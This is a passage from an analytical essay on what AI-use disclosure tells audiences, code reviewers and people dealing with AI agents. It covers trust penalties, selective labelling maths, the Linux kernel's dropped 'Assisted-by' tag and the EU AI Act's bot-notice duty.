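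The samples leave out some of the people labels are supposed to protect. The German participants were 31 years old on average and rated their internet skills highly, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older participants tended to believe the AI images more, but the study included too few older people to say how they respond to a missing label.

Real feeds also lack a control group once a platform labels AI content for everyone. Researchers outside the company can't switch the labels off for a random sample of users, though the platform could. Pennycook and colleagues complained in 2020 that Facebook had been unforthcoming with its data and had made independent studies very difficult. MIT News quoted Rand at the time as advising platforms to measure how warnings affect all other content, not only the posts that have them.

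## Who discloses, and what that does to the label's value

In the experiments on missing labels, researchers chose which posts were labeled. On real platforms, many labels depend on makers disclosing that they used AI. Makers who expect to lose trust or money by disclosing it have a reason to keep quiet, and people who want to deceive have a stronger one. What readers can learn from a label therefore depends partly on who is willing to attach it.

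### What people lose by admitting it

A disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, ratings or business that someone suffers for admitting to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured this penalty. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

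Even people who knew AI well and used it often lost trust. Trust also fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, for instance by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked the output. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, by contrast, the effect of the AI label disappeared once readers learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it. Both results can hold because Altay and Gilardi's participants judged whether a headline was accurate, while Schilke and Reimann's judged a person or a firm, and someone can believe a sentence and still think less of the writer for taking a shortcut.

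Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, so keeping quiet is risky. If admitting AI use lowers trust by an amount d and being exposed lowers it by a larger amount e, keeping quiet loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below d/e. If exposure lowers trust twice as much as admission, for example, that threshold is one half. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* adds that nobody knows yet whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

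### Money and attention

Evidence from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to unfinished projects, suggests that disclosing AI use can cost creators money. From 29 August 2023, Kickstarter required creators to declare whether and how they had used AI, and displayed their answers on the project's page. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after the rule began. They classified a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term from a long list, and used the other projects to estimate what would have happened without the rule. AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money than this estimate, from 23.9% fewer backers.

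That figure is the rule's effect on all AI-related projects, many of which disclosed nothing. About 15% of all projects were AI-related. If the share was similar after the rule, there were roughly 3,000 AI-related projects that year, but only 1,185 had a disclosure. Either the loss fell very heavily on the projects that disclosed, or part of it has another cause, such as backers growing tired of AI projects. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which makes the rule the likelier cause but doesn't rule out a change in backers' attitudes at the same time.

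Projects that disclosed AI use lost more if AI had produced most of the work, and less if the creator described its use in detail or in a personal, candid way. Very enthusiastic disclosures did worse. In follow-up experiments with 266 people, average willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale was 4.6 when AI had a minor role and 1.9 when it had a central one, mainly because people thought the creator who relied more on AI was less competent. Creators who rely heavily on AI therefore have the most to gain from understating it.

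*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory, and found that disclosure reduced viewers' engagement. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the study analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. In their experiments, Carney and colleagues traced the loss to a weaker "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond viewers feel with a creator, not to doubts about quality. Viewers felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort, so disclosures that pointed to more effort reduced the loss.

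Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. On emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and the "AI-enhanced" label lowered it by 24. On informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

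The loss may be smaller on a real platform than in an experiment, because people scrolling through a feed often don't look at the label. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, argues that many platforms make their labels easy to overlook, and says that, according to Meta's own figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels.

### Where disclosure cost little or nothing

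In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested how AI pictures affect demand for a news outlet. They asked 2,870 British adults to read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Each saw either a news agency's photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without an AI label. They could then ask for the outlet's weekly newsletter.

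| Picture with the article | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor its label made a significant difference to sign-ups. But the label was unlikely to lose the outlet many sign-ups when so few people took it in. Only about half of those who saw the labelled AI image thought afterwards that it was AI-generated, barely more than the share who thought so of the real photograph.

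People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to ask for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. If the belief caused that whole gap, a label that raised the share of people who held it by 6 points would lower sign-ups by only about 0.6 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. However, the researchers asked about the picture after people had chosen whether to sign up. People who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to call its picture fake, so the belief probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

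A label on a picture can also affect what readers think of the text. One participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which AI-generated news images lowered trust in the outlet compared with photographs. People responded better when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave cost as the reason.

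Disclosure doesn't always hurt the discloser, even when people notice it, as with Gallegos and colleagues' policy messages. Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, found that plays and likes of AI videos fell after a video platform introduced a disclosure policy, but that labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. They describe the findings as preliminary. Creators who label may also be more established or more careful than those who don't, which could explain the difference. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes a short-video study in which disclosure increased engagement but lowered the perceived quality of the content.

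The penalty for disclosing AI use seems to be largest when the audience is judging a person's skill, effort or sincerity, and smallest when people mainly want an argument or information. Teachers, designers and influencers would then have more reason than campaigners not to disclose it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

AI can also bring its users more attention. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used detection software to give 995,629 LinkedIn posts an AI score from 0 to 1. Among posts by the same author, engagement was 1.5% higher for each 0.1 increase in the score, which would be about 16% across the whole scale. Most of the difference came from AI-assisted posts being longer and having fewer links. The researchers didn't record whether authors admitted using AI, and authors may save AI for the posts they care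 about most. Still, a writer who gains readers by using AI and expects to lose them by admitting it has two reasons not to disclose.

Many people who don't disclose their AI use have no wish to deceive anyone. Some fear losing credit for their own work. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that a simple label would make others think "that I didn't do any work", and those open to disclosure generally preferred to explain how they had used AI. In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), fear of being judged made students less willing to disclose, and unclear rules made that fear worse. Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) thought that clients who disapproved could end a contract or demand a refund.

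Some people think using AI isn't worth mentioning. One freelancer compared disclosing it to discussing with a boss which email software to use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of workplaces, found that some workers saw no more need to talk about AI than about Excel, while others hid the signs of using it because of the stigma.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, turned the choice into a mathematical model. A creator can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. The model uses five quantities:

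- v is the value of the AI-made post to its audience when it has no label.
- f is the fraction of that value that remains when people know AI made the post. It is high for audiences that don't mind AI and low for those that do.
- β is the probability that the platform detects concealed AI.
- k is the fraction of the remaining value that survives when the platform catches a creator concealing AI.
- p is the platform's penalty for concealment.

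Leaving out commission and production costs, which don't affect the comparison, a creator who discloses earns fv. One who conceals earns, on average, β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v. Disclosing therefore pays more when

f > [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

With the values in the researchers' charts (β = 0.6 and k = 0.8), v = 1 and no penalty, a creator who uses AI earns more by disclosing it only if f is above 77%. If the audience would mark down a labelled post by a quarter, the creator would earn more by concealing. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 54%. Creators with the most sceptical audiences may give up AI altogether, while those with moderately sceptical audiences conceal it. The model also implies that a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit, even when the platform gains from it.

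The model doesn't include deceivers, but they are easy to add. Someone who fakes a video of a battle has an f close to zero, because almost nobody would believe the footage if it were accurately labeled. They can't film the real event instead, because it never happened. They therefore do better by concealing the AI unless the penalty exceeds (1 − β)v/β, which is two thirds of the post's value when the platform detects 60% of concealed AI. Meta's decision in December 2026 to stop recommending undisclosed realistic AI posts is one such penalty. This penalty matters less to someone who can open a new account each week than to a photographer with a following.

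### Disclosure on misleading posts

Selective disclosure means that honest makers label their AI use more often than deceptive ones. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. In audits, deepfakes found by searching for risky subjects had labels less often than those found by searching for AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked the captions of the 43 deepfakes on risky subjects and found that only one creator had mentioned AI.

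For *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos collected more than 150,000 X posts that had Community Notes. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 11% of the notes referred to AI, but only 1% of the posts' captions did. That would suggest roughly one in eleven people who made misleading AI posts had mentioned AI. The true share may be higher, since users have less reason to write a note on a post that already mentions AI.

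### A thousand posts

Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 300 of them made by AI. Of the AI posts, 30 are misleading and 270 are harmless. Of the other 700, 35 are misleading. In total, the feed has 65 misleading posts, or 6.5%.

| Which AI posts carry a label | Labelled posts that mislead | Unlabelled posts that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30 of 300 (10%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| 60% of the harmless ones and 10% of the misleading ones | 3 of 165 (1.8%) | 62 of 835 (7.4%) |

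With perfect labels, a labelled post is twice as likely to mislead as an unlabelled one, so readers can reasonably treat the label as a mild warning. With selective labels, a labelled post is only about a quarter as likely to mislead as an unlabelled one. Every label is still correct, but a label is now a sign of an honest maker. A reader who still treats it as a warning will doubt 54 harmless posts for every misleading one.

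Bayes' rule gives the condition for the label to be a warning. It is easiest to write in odds, the number of misleading posts for each harmless one:

odds that a labelled post misleads = odds that any post misleads × P(label | misleading) / P(label | not misleading)

P(label | misleading) is the share of misleading posts that carry a label, and P(label | not misleading) is the share of other posts that do. A label is evidence that a post is misleading only if the first share is larger than the second. In the selective case, 3 of the 65 misleading posts have a label (4.6%), compared with 162 of the 935 others (17.3%), so a label lowers the odds that a post is misleading to about a quarter of what they were.

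Only AI posts get labels here, so each share is the product of two numbers: how many of those posts AI made, and how many of the AI-made ones carry a label. AI made 30 of the 65 misleading posts (46.2%) and 270 of the 935 harmless ones (28.9%). If m is the coverage of misleading AI posts and h is the coverage of harmless ones, the condition is

0.462 × m > 0.289 × h, or m/h > 0.626

Misleading AI posts must therefore carry labels at least 63% as often as harmless ones. If h is 60%, m must be above 37.5%, so at least 12 of the 30 misleading AI posts in the example would need labels, but only three have them.

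### What the result depends on

The 63% threshold comes from the assumption that AI posts mislead twice as often as other posts. If they misled equally often, the threshold would be 100%, and labeled posts would be less likely to mislead than unlabeled ones if misleading AI posts were labeled any less often than harmless ones. The European fact-checkers' counts suggest that AI made about 15% of misleading items. If AI also made 5% of harmless posts, the threshold would be 33%, lower than in the example. But if AI made 30% of harmless posts, misleading AI posts would have to be labeled twice as often as harmless ones, and labeled posts would be less likely to mislead than unlabeled ones even if every AI post were labeled. The 30% case becomes more likely as people use AI for more of their everyday posts.

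The example also assumes that makers of misleading AI posts hardly ever label them, as if all of them meant to deceive. Some will have got a fact wrong or not expected anyone to take a joke seriously. Suppose half of the 30 misleading AI posts come from such people, who label 60% of their posts, like everyone else, while deceivers still label 10%. Then m is 35%, just short of the threshold, and labelled posts are almost as likely to mislead as unlabelled ones (6.1% compared with 6.6%).

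Platforms can narrow the gap by labelling posts without the maker's help. If software caught half of the AI posts that makers had left unlabelled, m would rise from 10% to 55% and h from 60% to 80%. The label would become a weak warning again, with 7.1% of labelled posts misleading and 6.3% of unlabelled ones. But this assumes that the software catches deceivers' posts as often as honest makers' posts. Deceivers have more reason to strip out metadata or choose a tool that adds none, while honest makers usually leave it in place.

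Legal duties could widen the gap. The EU's visible-label rule applies to professional publishers, including dishonest ones, but a regulator can find a newspaper or an advertising agency much more easily than an anonymous account. If the rule raised h to 90% and left m at 10%, only 1.2% of labelled posts would mislead.

Mistaken labels on posts made without AI have a smaller effect. If 2% of those 700 posts were labelled, the share of labelled posts that mislead would rise from 1.8% to 2.1%.

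The calculation also assumes that makers' behaviour stays fixed, although a disclosure penalty should change it. Suppose the penalty leads honest makers to stop labelling their posts until only 10% of harmless AI posts carry a label, the same share as for misleading AI posts. Three of the 30 labelled posts (10%) would then be misleading, compared with 6.4% of the unlabelled posts. Labelled posts would again be more likely to mislead than unlabelled ones, but 62 of the 65 misleading posts would not carry a label.

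## What disclosure of AI-written code tells a reviewer

A programmer's proposed change to a shared program goes in only if another programmer, the reviewer, accepts it. Each accepted change is stored with a short note, the commit message, explaining what changed and why. The note can also include tags, which are lines in a fixed format that usually name the people who worked on the change. Some projects have used a tag to disclose that AI helped.

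A reviewer needs to know whether the change works, whether the submitter understands it, whether anyone tested it, whether the project may legally use it, and who will maintain it. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover source code, so projects decide for themselves what contributors must disclose. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced an AI tag in April 2026 and agreed to drop it in October. They argued about it on a public mailing list, so their reasons are unusually easy to follow.

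### Two tags on one patch

Every patch, or proposed change, to the kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" tag with the name of the person submitting it. By adding this tag, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence.

The AI tag originated at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of senior Linux kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the meeting agreed that a human must be responsible for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written rule, which arrived with version 7.0 of the kernel, asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on any patch made with AI help. At first, the tag had to name the tool and the model. That spring, *docs: add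 an Assisted-by mention* (2026), a proposed addition to the kernel's submission guide, warned that leaving the tag out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The submitter must review all the AI-written code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. For a while, a patch could therefore carry one tag describing how it was made and another naming the person responsible for it.

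| What the reviewer wants to know | What "Assisted-by" shows | What "Signed-off-by" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Nothing | Nothing directly, but someone has taken responsibility for it |
| Did anyone test it? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Does the submitter understand it? | Nothing, though it may prompt the reviewer to ask | The submitter had a duty to review any AI-written code |
| May the project legally use it? | Nothing, though it may prompt the reviewer to ask | The submitter certifies that it may |
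| Who will look after it? | Nothing | A name to contact, though that person may have moved on |

### Few contributors used the tag

Linux kernel developers made 18,533 changes for version 7.3 through its seventh test release. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on a report by the Linux news site LWN, reports that 1,884 of them, or about 10%, had an "Assisted-by" tag. At the October 2026 summit in Prague, the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that around 90% of contributors now use large language models. The share of AI-assisted patches could be lower, since contributors who use AI may not use it every time. But even if that share were only 50%, four out of five AI-assisted patches would have lacked the tag.

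Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule. Others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash, as people do in other fields where admitting AI use reduces trust. Maintainers, who look after particular parts of the kernel and decide which patches to accept, did little to enforce the rule. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote on the mailing list in July that at least one maintainer was deleting the disclosure tags before accepting patches.

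By then several developers wanted to weaken or drop the rule. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. Corbet circulated that change, and it was in the rules by September. Jeff Layton wanted to remove the tag because many people ignored it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel.

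By October, Kroah-Hartman had changed sides, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the tag or drop it, and attendees chose to drop it. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, but its rules on human review and sign-off are unchanged.

Contributors still have some duty to disclose. A separate page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, explains that knowing which parts of a contribution came from tools helps protect reviewers' scarce time. Linuxiac reports that these guidelines would stay in place. The summit suggested putting the information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches to reviewers but doesn't become part of the code's permanent history.

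Other projects have gone further and refused AI-written code. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted it, but names none of them, so "most" deserves some caution. Enforcing a ban also requires knowing whether someone used AI, which kernel maintainers couldn't establish, and a contributor who would have left out the tag can just as easily ignore the ban.

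### The same code, rated lower

Reviewers may also judge a patch differently once they know AI helped. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, which they were told another engineer had written either alone or with AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

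The software industry publication LeadDev reports that the penalty was 6% when reviewers thought the author was a man and 13% when they thought it was a woman. Male engineers who didn't use AI rated women who used it 26% lower. LeadDev also reports that the 9% drop was in ratings of the code, whereas the study's abstract describes it as a drop in ratings of the author's competence.

If the reviewers rated the code lower, they were wrong, because the code was the same. A lower competence rating is easier to defend, since someone who writes good code alone has shown more skill than someone who had help. But that doesn't explain why women's competence ratings fell about twice as much as men's for the same code and the same help.

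The experiment tested a short piece of code, not a patch that a reviewer would have to deal with for years. A real reviewer can also run the code, ask the author questions and look at the author's earlier work, any of which might reduce the penalty. Still, the kernel maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski wrote in July that seeing the tag on a reasonable contribution made him suspicious and caused "unnecessary prejudice". He said he trusts or distrusts the person, whatever tool they used.

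### When nearly everyone uses AI

Even an honest yes-or-no tag becomes less informative as AI use becomes normal. Information theory measures how much someone learns from an answer in bits, where one bit is what they learn from the result of a fair coin toss. If a share p of patches involve AI and every one of those has a tag, the average information in the tag is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

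| Share of patches made with AI | Average information in an honest tag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

If 95% of patches involve AI, a reviewer who guesses "AI" without seeing a tag will be right 19 times out of 20. These figures measure only what the reviewer learns about AI use, but the reviewer mainly wants to know whether the code is good. Suppose 8% of AI-assisted patches have a serious flaw, compared with 4% of the others. If half of all patches involve AI, the average risk is 6%, and a tag raises the reviewer's estimate to 8%. If 95% involve AI, the average is 7.8%, and a tag raises the estimate by only 0.2 points.

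The kernel's tag was much less informative than this because most people left it out. If 90% of patches involved AI and only 10% of all patches carried the tag, a reviewer who saw no tag could raise their estimate of the chance that a person wrote the patch alone from 10% to only 11%. On average, the tag would carry about 0.016 bits, roughly a thirtieth of what a tag that everyone applied honestly would carry at the same rate of AI use.

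At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said that it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. If everyone followed the rules, either tag would give reviewers the same information, because the absence of one would mean the same as the presence of the other. In practice, a contributor who used AI could forget to add "Assisted-by" but would have to lie to add "Not-assisted-by". Whichever tag applied to fewer patches would also add fewer lines for reviewers to read.

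### How much help counts

The share of AI-assisted patches depends on what counts as assistance. In a July reply on the kernel mailing list, Burkov (2026) listed seven ways of using AI, ranging from having it write a whole patch to learning something from the AI summary above Google search results. The list also included using AI to explore designs, track down a bug, review a finished patch or research a piece of code.

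Burkov had been adding the tag only when an LLM wrote the patch, whether or not a person then checked every line. Burkov thought that extending it to design, debugging and review would put it on practically every patch and make the distinction meaningless. Kernel developers already use AI to review patches. Posch reports that Jakub Kicinski has secured a budget for this and runs several models on each patch to weed out made-up findings. If that review counted as assistance, every patch in Kicinski's area would be AI-assisted, and the tag would carry no information.

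Burkov's narrower rule has a different weakness. It puts the same tag on a patch nobody has read and on one whose author checked every line, although a reviewer would treat the two very differently.

Several developers therefore wanted the tag to describe what AI had done. Laurent Pinchart suggested adding a comment, such as "generate some test cases". Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught an AI agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" in its commit messages, where "codegen" means writing the code. Three yes-or-no items can carry up to three bits of information, and a reviewer who learns that AI wrote both the code and its tests knows to check the tests more carefully. Ryabitsev found this easy to set up. Because the agent writes the tag, contributors don't have to remember it, although anyone could still delete it.

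Layton preferred the cover letter because contributors could explain more there. Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer who wanted to keep the tag, answered that reviewers can immediately spot and search for a standard line, which is harder with "vague paragraphs". The summit decided in Layton's favor.

### Sorting the flood

Reviewers have good reasons to want disclosure despite these limits, the most pressing being their limited time. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reports that some open-source maintainers complain of a flood of careless AI-written submissions and fabricated bug reports. A person may need hours to find what is wrong with a plausible patch that a program can produce in minutes. Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart said in July that they used disclosure to decide how to review a patch, and Pinchart also used it to set priorities.

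People who send careless patches are the least likely to disclose their use of AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, made this point in January, before the tag had become part of a kernel release. Vlastimil Babka added in July that nobody can enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and a maintainer has no definite proof, so the tag penalises only the honest. If reviewers gave extra scrutiny to tagged patches, much of it would go to contributors careful enough to read the rules.

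Stoakes (2026), replying in the thread *simplify attribution*, disagreed that incomplete information was worthless. Stoakes described the tag as a simple way to raise the subject of AI with a contributor, and said the rule made it easier to turn away people who hid their AI use. Stoakes had once rejected what looked like a blatant AI submission and found defending the decision very unpleasant.

This argument supports the rule more than it supports the tag. A rule that many people break can still give a maintainer grounds for saying no, just as a speed limit lets the police stop a driver on a road where most people speed. But maintainers could get the same protection without disclosure. Jori Koolstra proposed letting them ignore what they perceive as careless AI work without having to defend that judgment. Stoakes agreed, provided the project made it completely clear that this was allowed.

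### Tracing a flaw afterwards

A permanent tag could also help people investigate problems later. Stoakes argued that maintainers could more easily press for removing a harmful patch if the history showed that an LLM wrote it, and that they could use the tags to work out how often AI-written code has bugs. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical post on a personal blog, complains that without the tag nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. Torvalds half-seriously blamed AI for an unusually large test release in September, and Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026) points out that the tag could have settled the question.

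It probably couldn't have, with so few patches tagged. Suppose again that 90% of patches involve AI, 10% carry the tag, and 8% of AI-assisted patches have a serious flaw, compared with 4% of the others. The flaw rate would be 8% among tagged patches and about 7.6% among untagged ones, because AI also helped with eight out of nine of those. An auditor would see a gap of 0.4 percentage points, when the real gap is 4. With only 1,884 tagged patches, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

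If people who disclose are more careful, and only 6% of their patches have serious flaws, tagged patches would look safer than untagged ones even though AI-assisted patches were twice as likely as the others to be flawed.

The tag's first format, which named the model, was the most useful for tracing a repeated flaw. If a particular model turned out to keep making the same security mistake, developers could have searched the history for patches with its name, though they would have found only those whose contributors disclosed it. Brauner's shorter tag removed the name in July. Moving disclosure to the cover letter makes the search slower still, because an investigator would have to follow a link from each patch to the original mailing-list message.

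### Whose code it is

An "Assisted-by" tag doesn't show whether an AI tool has copied somebody else's copyrighted code. The sign-off makes the submitter responsible for the licence, but a person who certifies AI-written code may have no practical way of knowing where it came from. Kozlowski doubted that the tags would help if a court later ruled against AI-written code, and asked whether the kernel's developers would really go through the history and remove every tagged patch.

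LPAR raises the other question, whether copyright protects AI-written code at all. The kernel's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and enforcing that requirement depends on copyright. LPAR quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people can claim copyright in their own contributions to a work that also includes AI-generated material. LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI wrote, nobody will be able to enforce the GPL on it in the United States.

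That conclusion goes too far. The guidance concerns what an applicant should claim when registering a work, and it leaves people's rights in their own contributions intact. The kernel also has decades of code from before these tools existed. LPAR's view that good records would make a dispute easier to resolve is more plausible, though LPAR concedes that the courts haven't settled the law. But the old tag was a poor record for this purpose too, because it marked whole patches rather than lines and didn't separate code a person had rewritten from code a person had merely accepted.

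### Evidence the reviewer can check

Torvalds thinks what matters is whether contributors understand what they submit. When Pinchart argued in October that the project still needed to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, and write in assembly language instead.

The comparison with compilers only partly works. Reviewers don't read a compiler's output, because compilers translate reliably and the reviewer can check the source code that a person wrote. An AI coding tool's output is the source code, so somebody has to read it. Torvalds is right that a tool's name doesn't show whether its user is competent, but a reviewer who knows that nobody wrote the code by hand has more reason to ask whether anybody understands it.

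When someone uses an AI assistant to find and fix bugs, the kernel's current rules require more useful evidence than a tag. The assistant must try to create a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug isn't real. Otherwise, it must write a fix and check it with the reproducer or a fresh analysis. If it couldn't build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The assistant must never send anything itself, so a person has to review the result and submit it.

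A reviewer can run the reproducer before and after the fix to see whether the bug goes away. The result doesn't depend on the submitter's honesty or on how many other people use AI, though a fix can pass this test and still break something else. Admitting that nobody tested a fix is also a disclosure that relies on the submitter's honesty, but it gives the reviewer information they would have asked for.

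The presence of a "Signed-off-by" line carries no information by the formula for the AI tag, because every patch must have one. The line is useful because it names the contributor. Reviewers know from experience whose patches tend to work and who answers questions when something breaks, and contributors who sign careless work risk their reputations.

A newcomer has no such reputation, so Kozlowski's practice of trusting the person is little help to a reviewer. LPAR quotes LWN's account of the summit, where Torvalds said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code. Koolstra tries to review corrections from first-time contributors but doesn't bother if they "reek of AI", because the point of reviewing them is to help people join the community. For Koolstra, AI use matters even if the patch works, since an LLM-written patch shows little about whether the newcomer is learning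 the kernel or will stay to maintain it.

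## What identifying an AI agent tells the other side

Someone who answers a phone call from an AI agent, or a business that receives an online order from one, has to decide what to do almost at once, whereas a code reviewer can take a week over a patch. They can't learn from the statement "This is an AI" whom the agent acts for, what it is allowed to do, or who is liable if something goes wrong, though it may prompt them to ask.

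People talking to a machine can ask whether it is one, and EU law gives them a right to know. But when software visits a website on a user's behalf, the website has to rely on whatever the software sends.

### A person talking to a machine

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

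The "obvious" exemption probably covers less than it once did. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

The duty in Article 50(1) covers only the fact that an AI is involved. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the staff should learn that the caller is a machine, but the article doesn't entitle them to know who wants the table or who will pay if nobody turns up.

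The notice also does not settle who is liable. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal heard a complaint from a customer whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. According to the tribunal, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay because the chatbot was part of its website. The customer's claim depended on who ran the chatbot, and would have been much the same if a clerk had written the reply.

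### What revealing a bot does to the conversation

The best-known experiment on revealing a bot is a sales trial from before modern chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a bot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

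Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure did less harm when it came later in the call or when the customer had experience with AI.

That 79.7% is the seller's loss and doesn't show whether customers were worse off. Someone who hangs up on a bot may miss a good offer or avoid a bad one, and the notice doesn't help them tell which. The finding about late disclosure gives sellers a reason to delay the notice until the customer is interested. Article 50 rules that out in the EU by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

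In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The researchers paired each participant with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of believing the partner was a human or a bot.

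In one experimental game, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bots were human. Disclosure removed this advantage, and people's bias persisted even as the bot kept cooperating. Disclosure also made their predictions worse, because they expected less cooperation than the bot offered. The bot in this experiment was cooperative, but an unknown bot online may not be.

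Both studies predate today's language models, but newer work suggests that the penalty persists in some kinds of conversation. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received AI-generated replies. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that AI had helped the supposed human. The penalty applied mainly to replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

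Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label left the persuasive effect of policy arguments almost unchanged. Someone who wants comfort, however, has reason to care whether anyone is there to feel concern for them, so "this is an AI" is close to the information they need. A customer with a refund dispute needs to know whether the bot has authority to grant a refund.

### How a visiting agent identifies itself

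Article 50(1) protects people, so it does not require an agent that only loads pages and clicks buttons to identify itself to the website. Whether the site can recognise the agent depends on the signals in the agent's requests.

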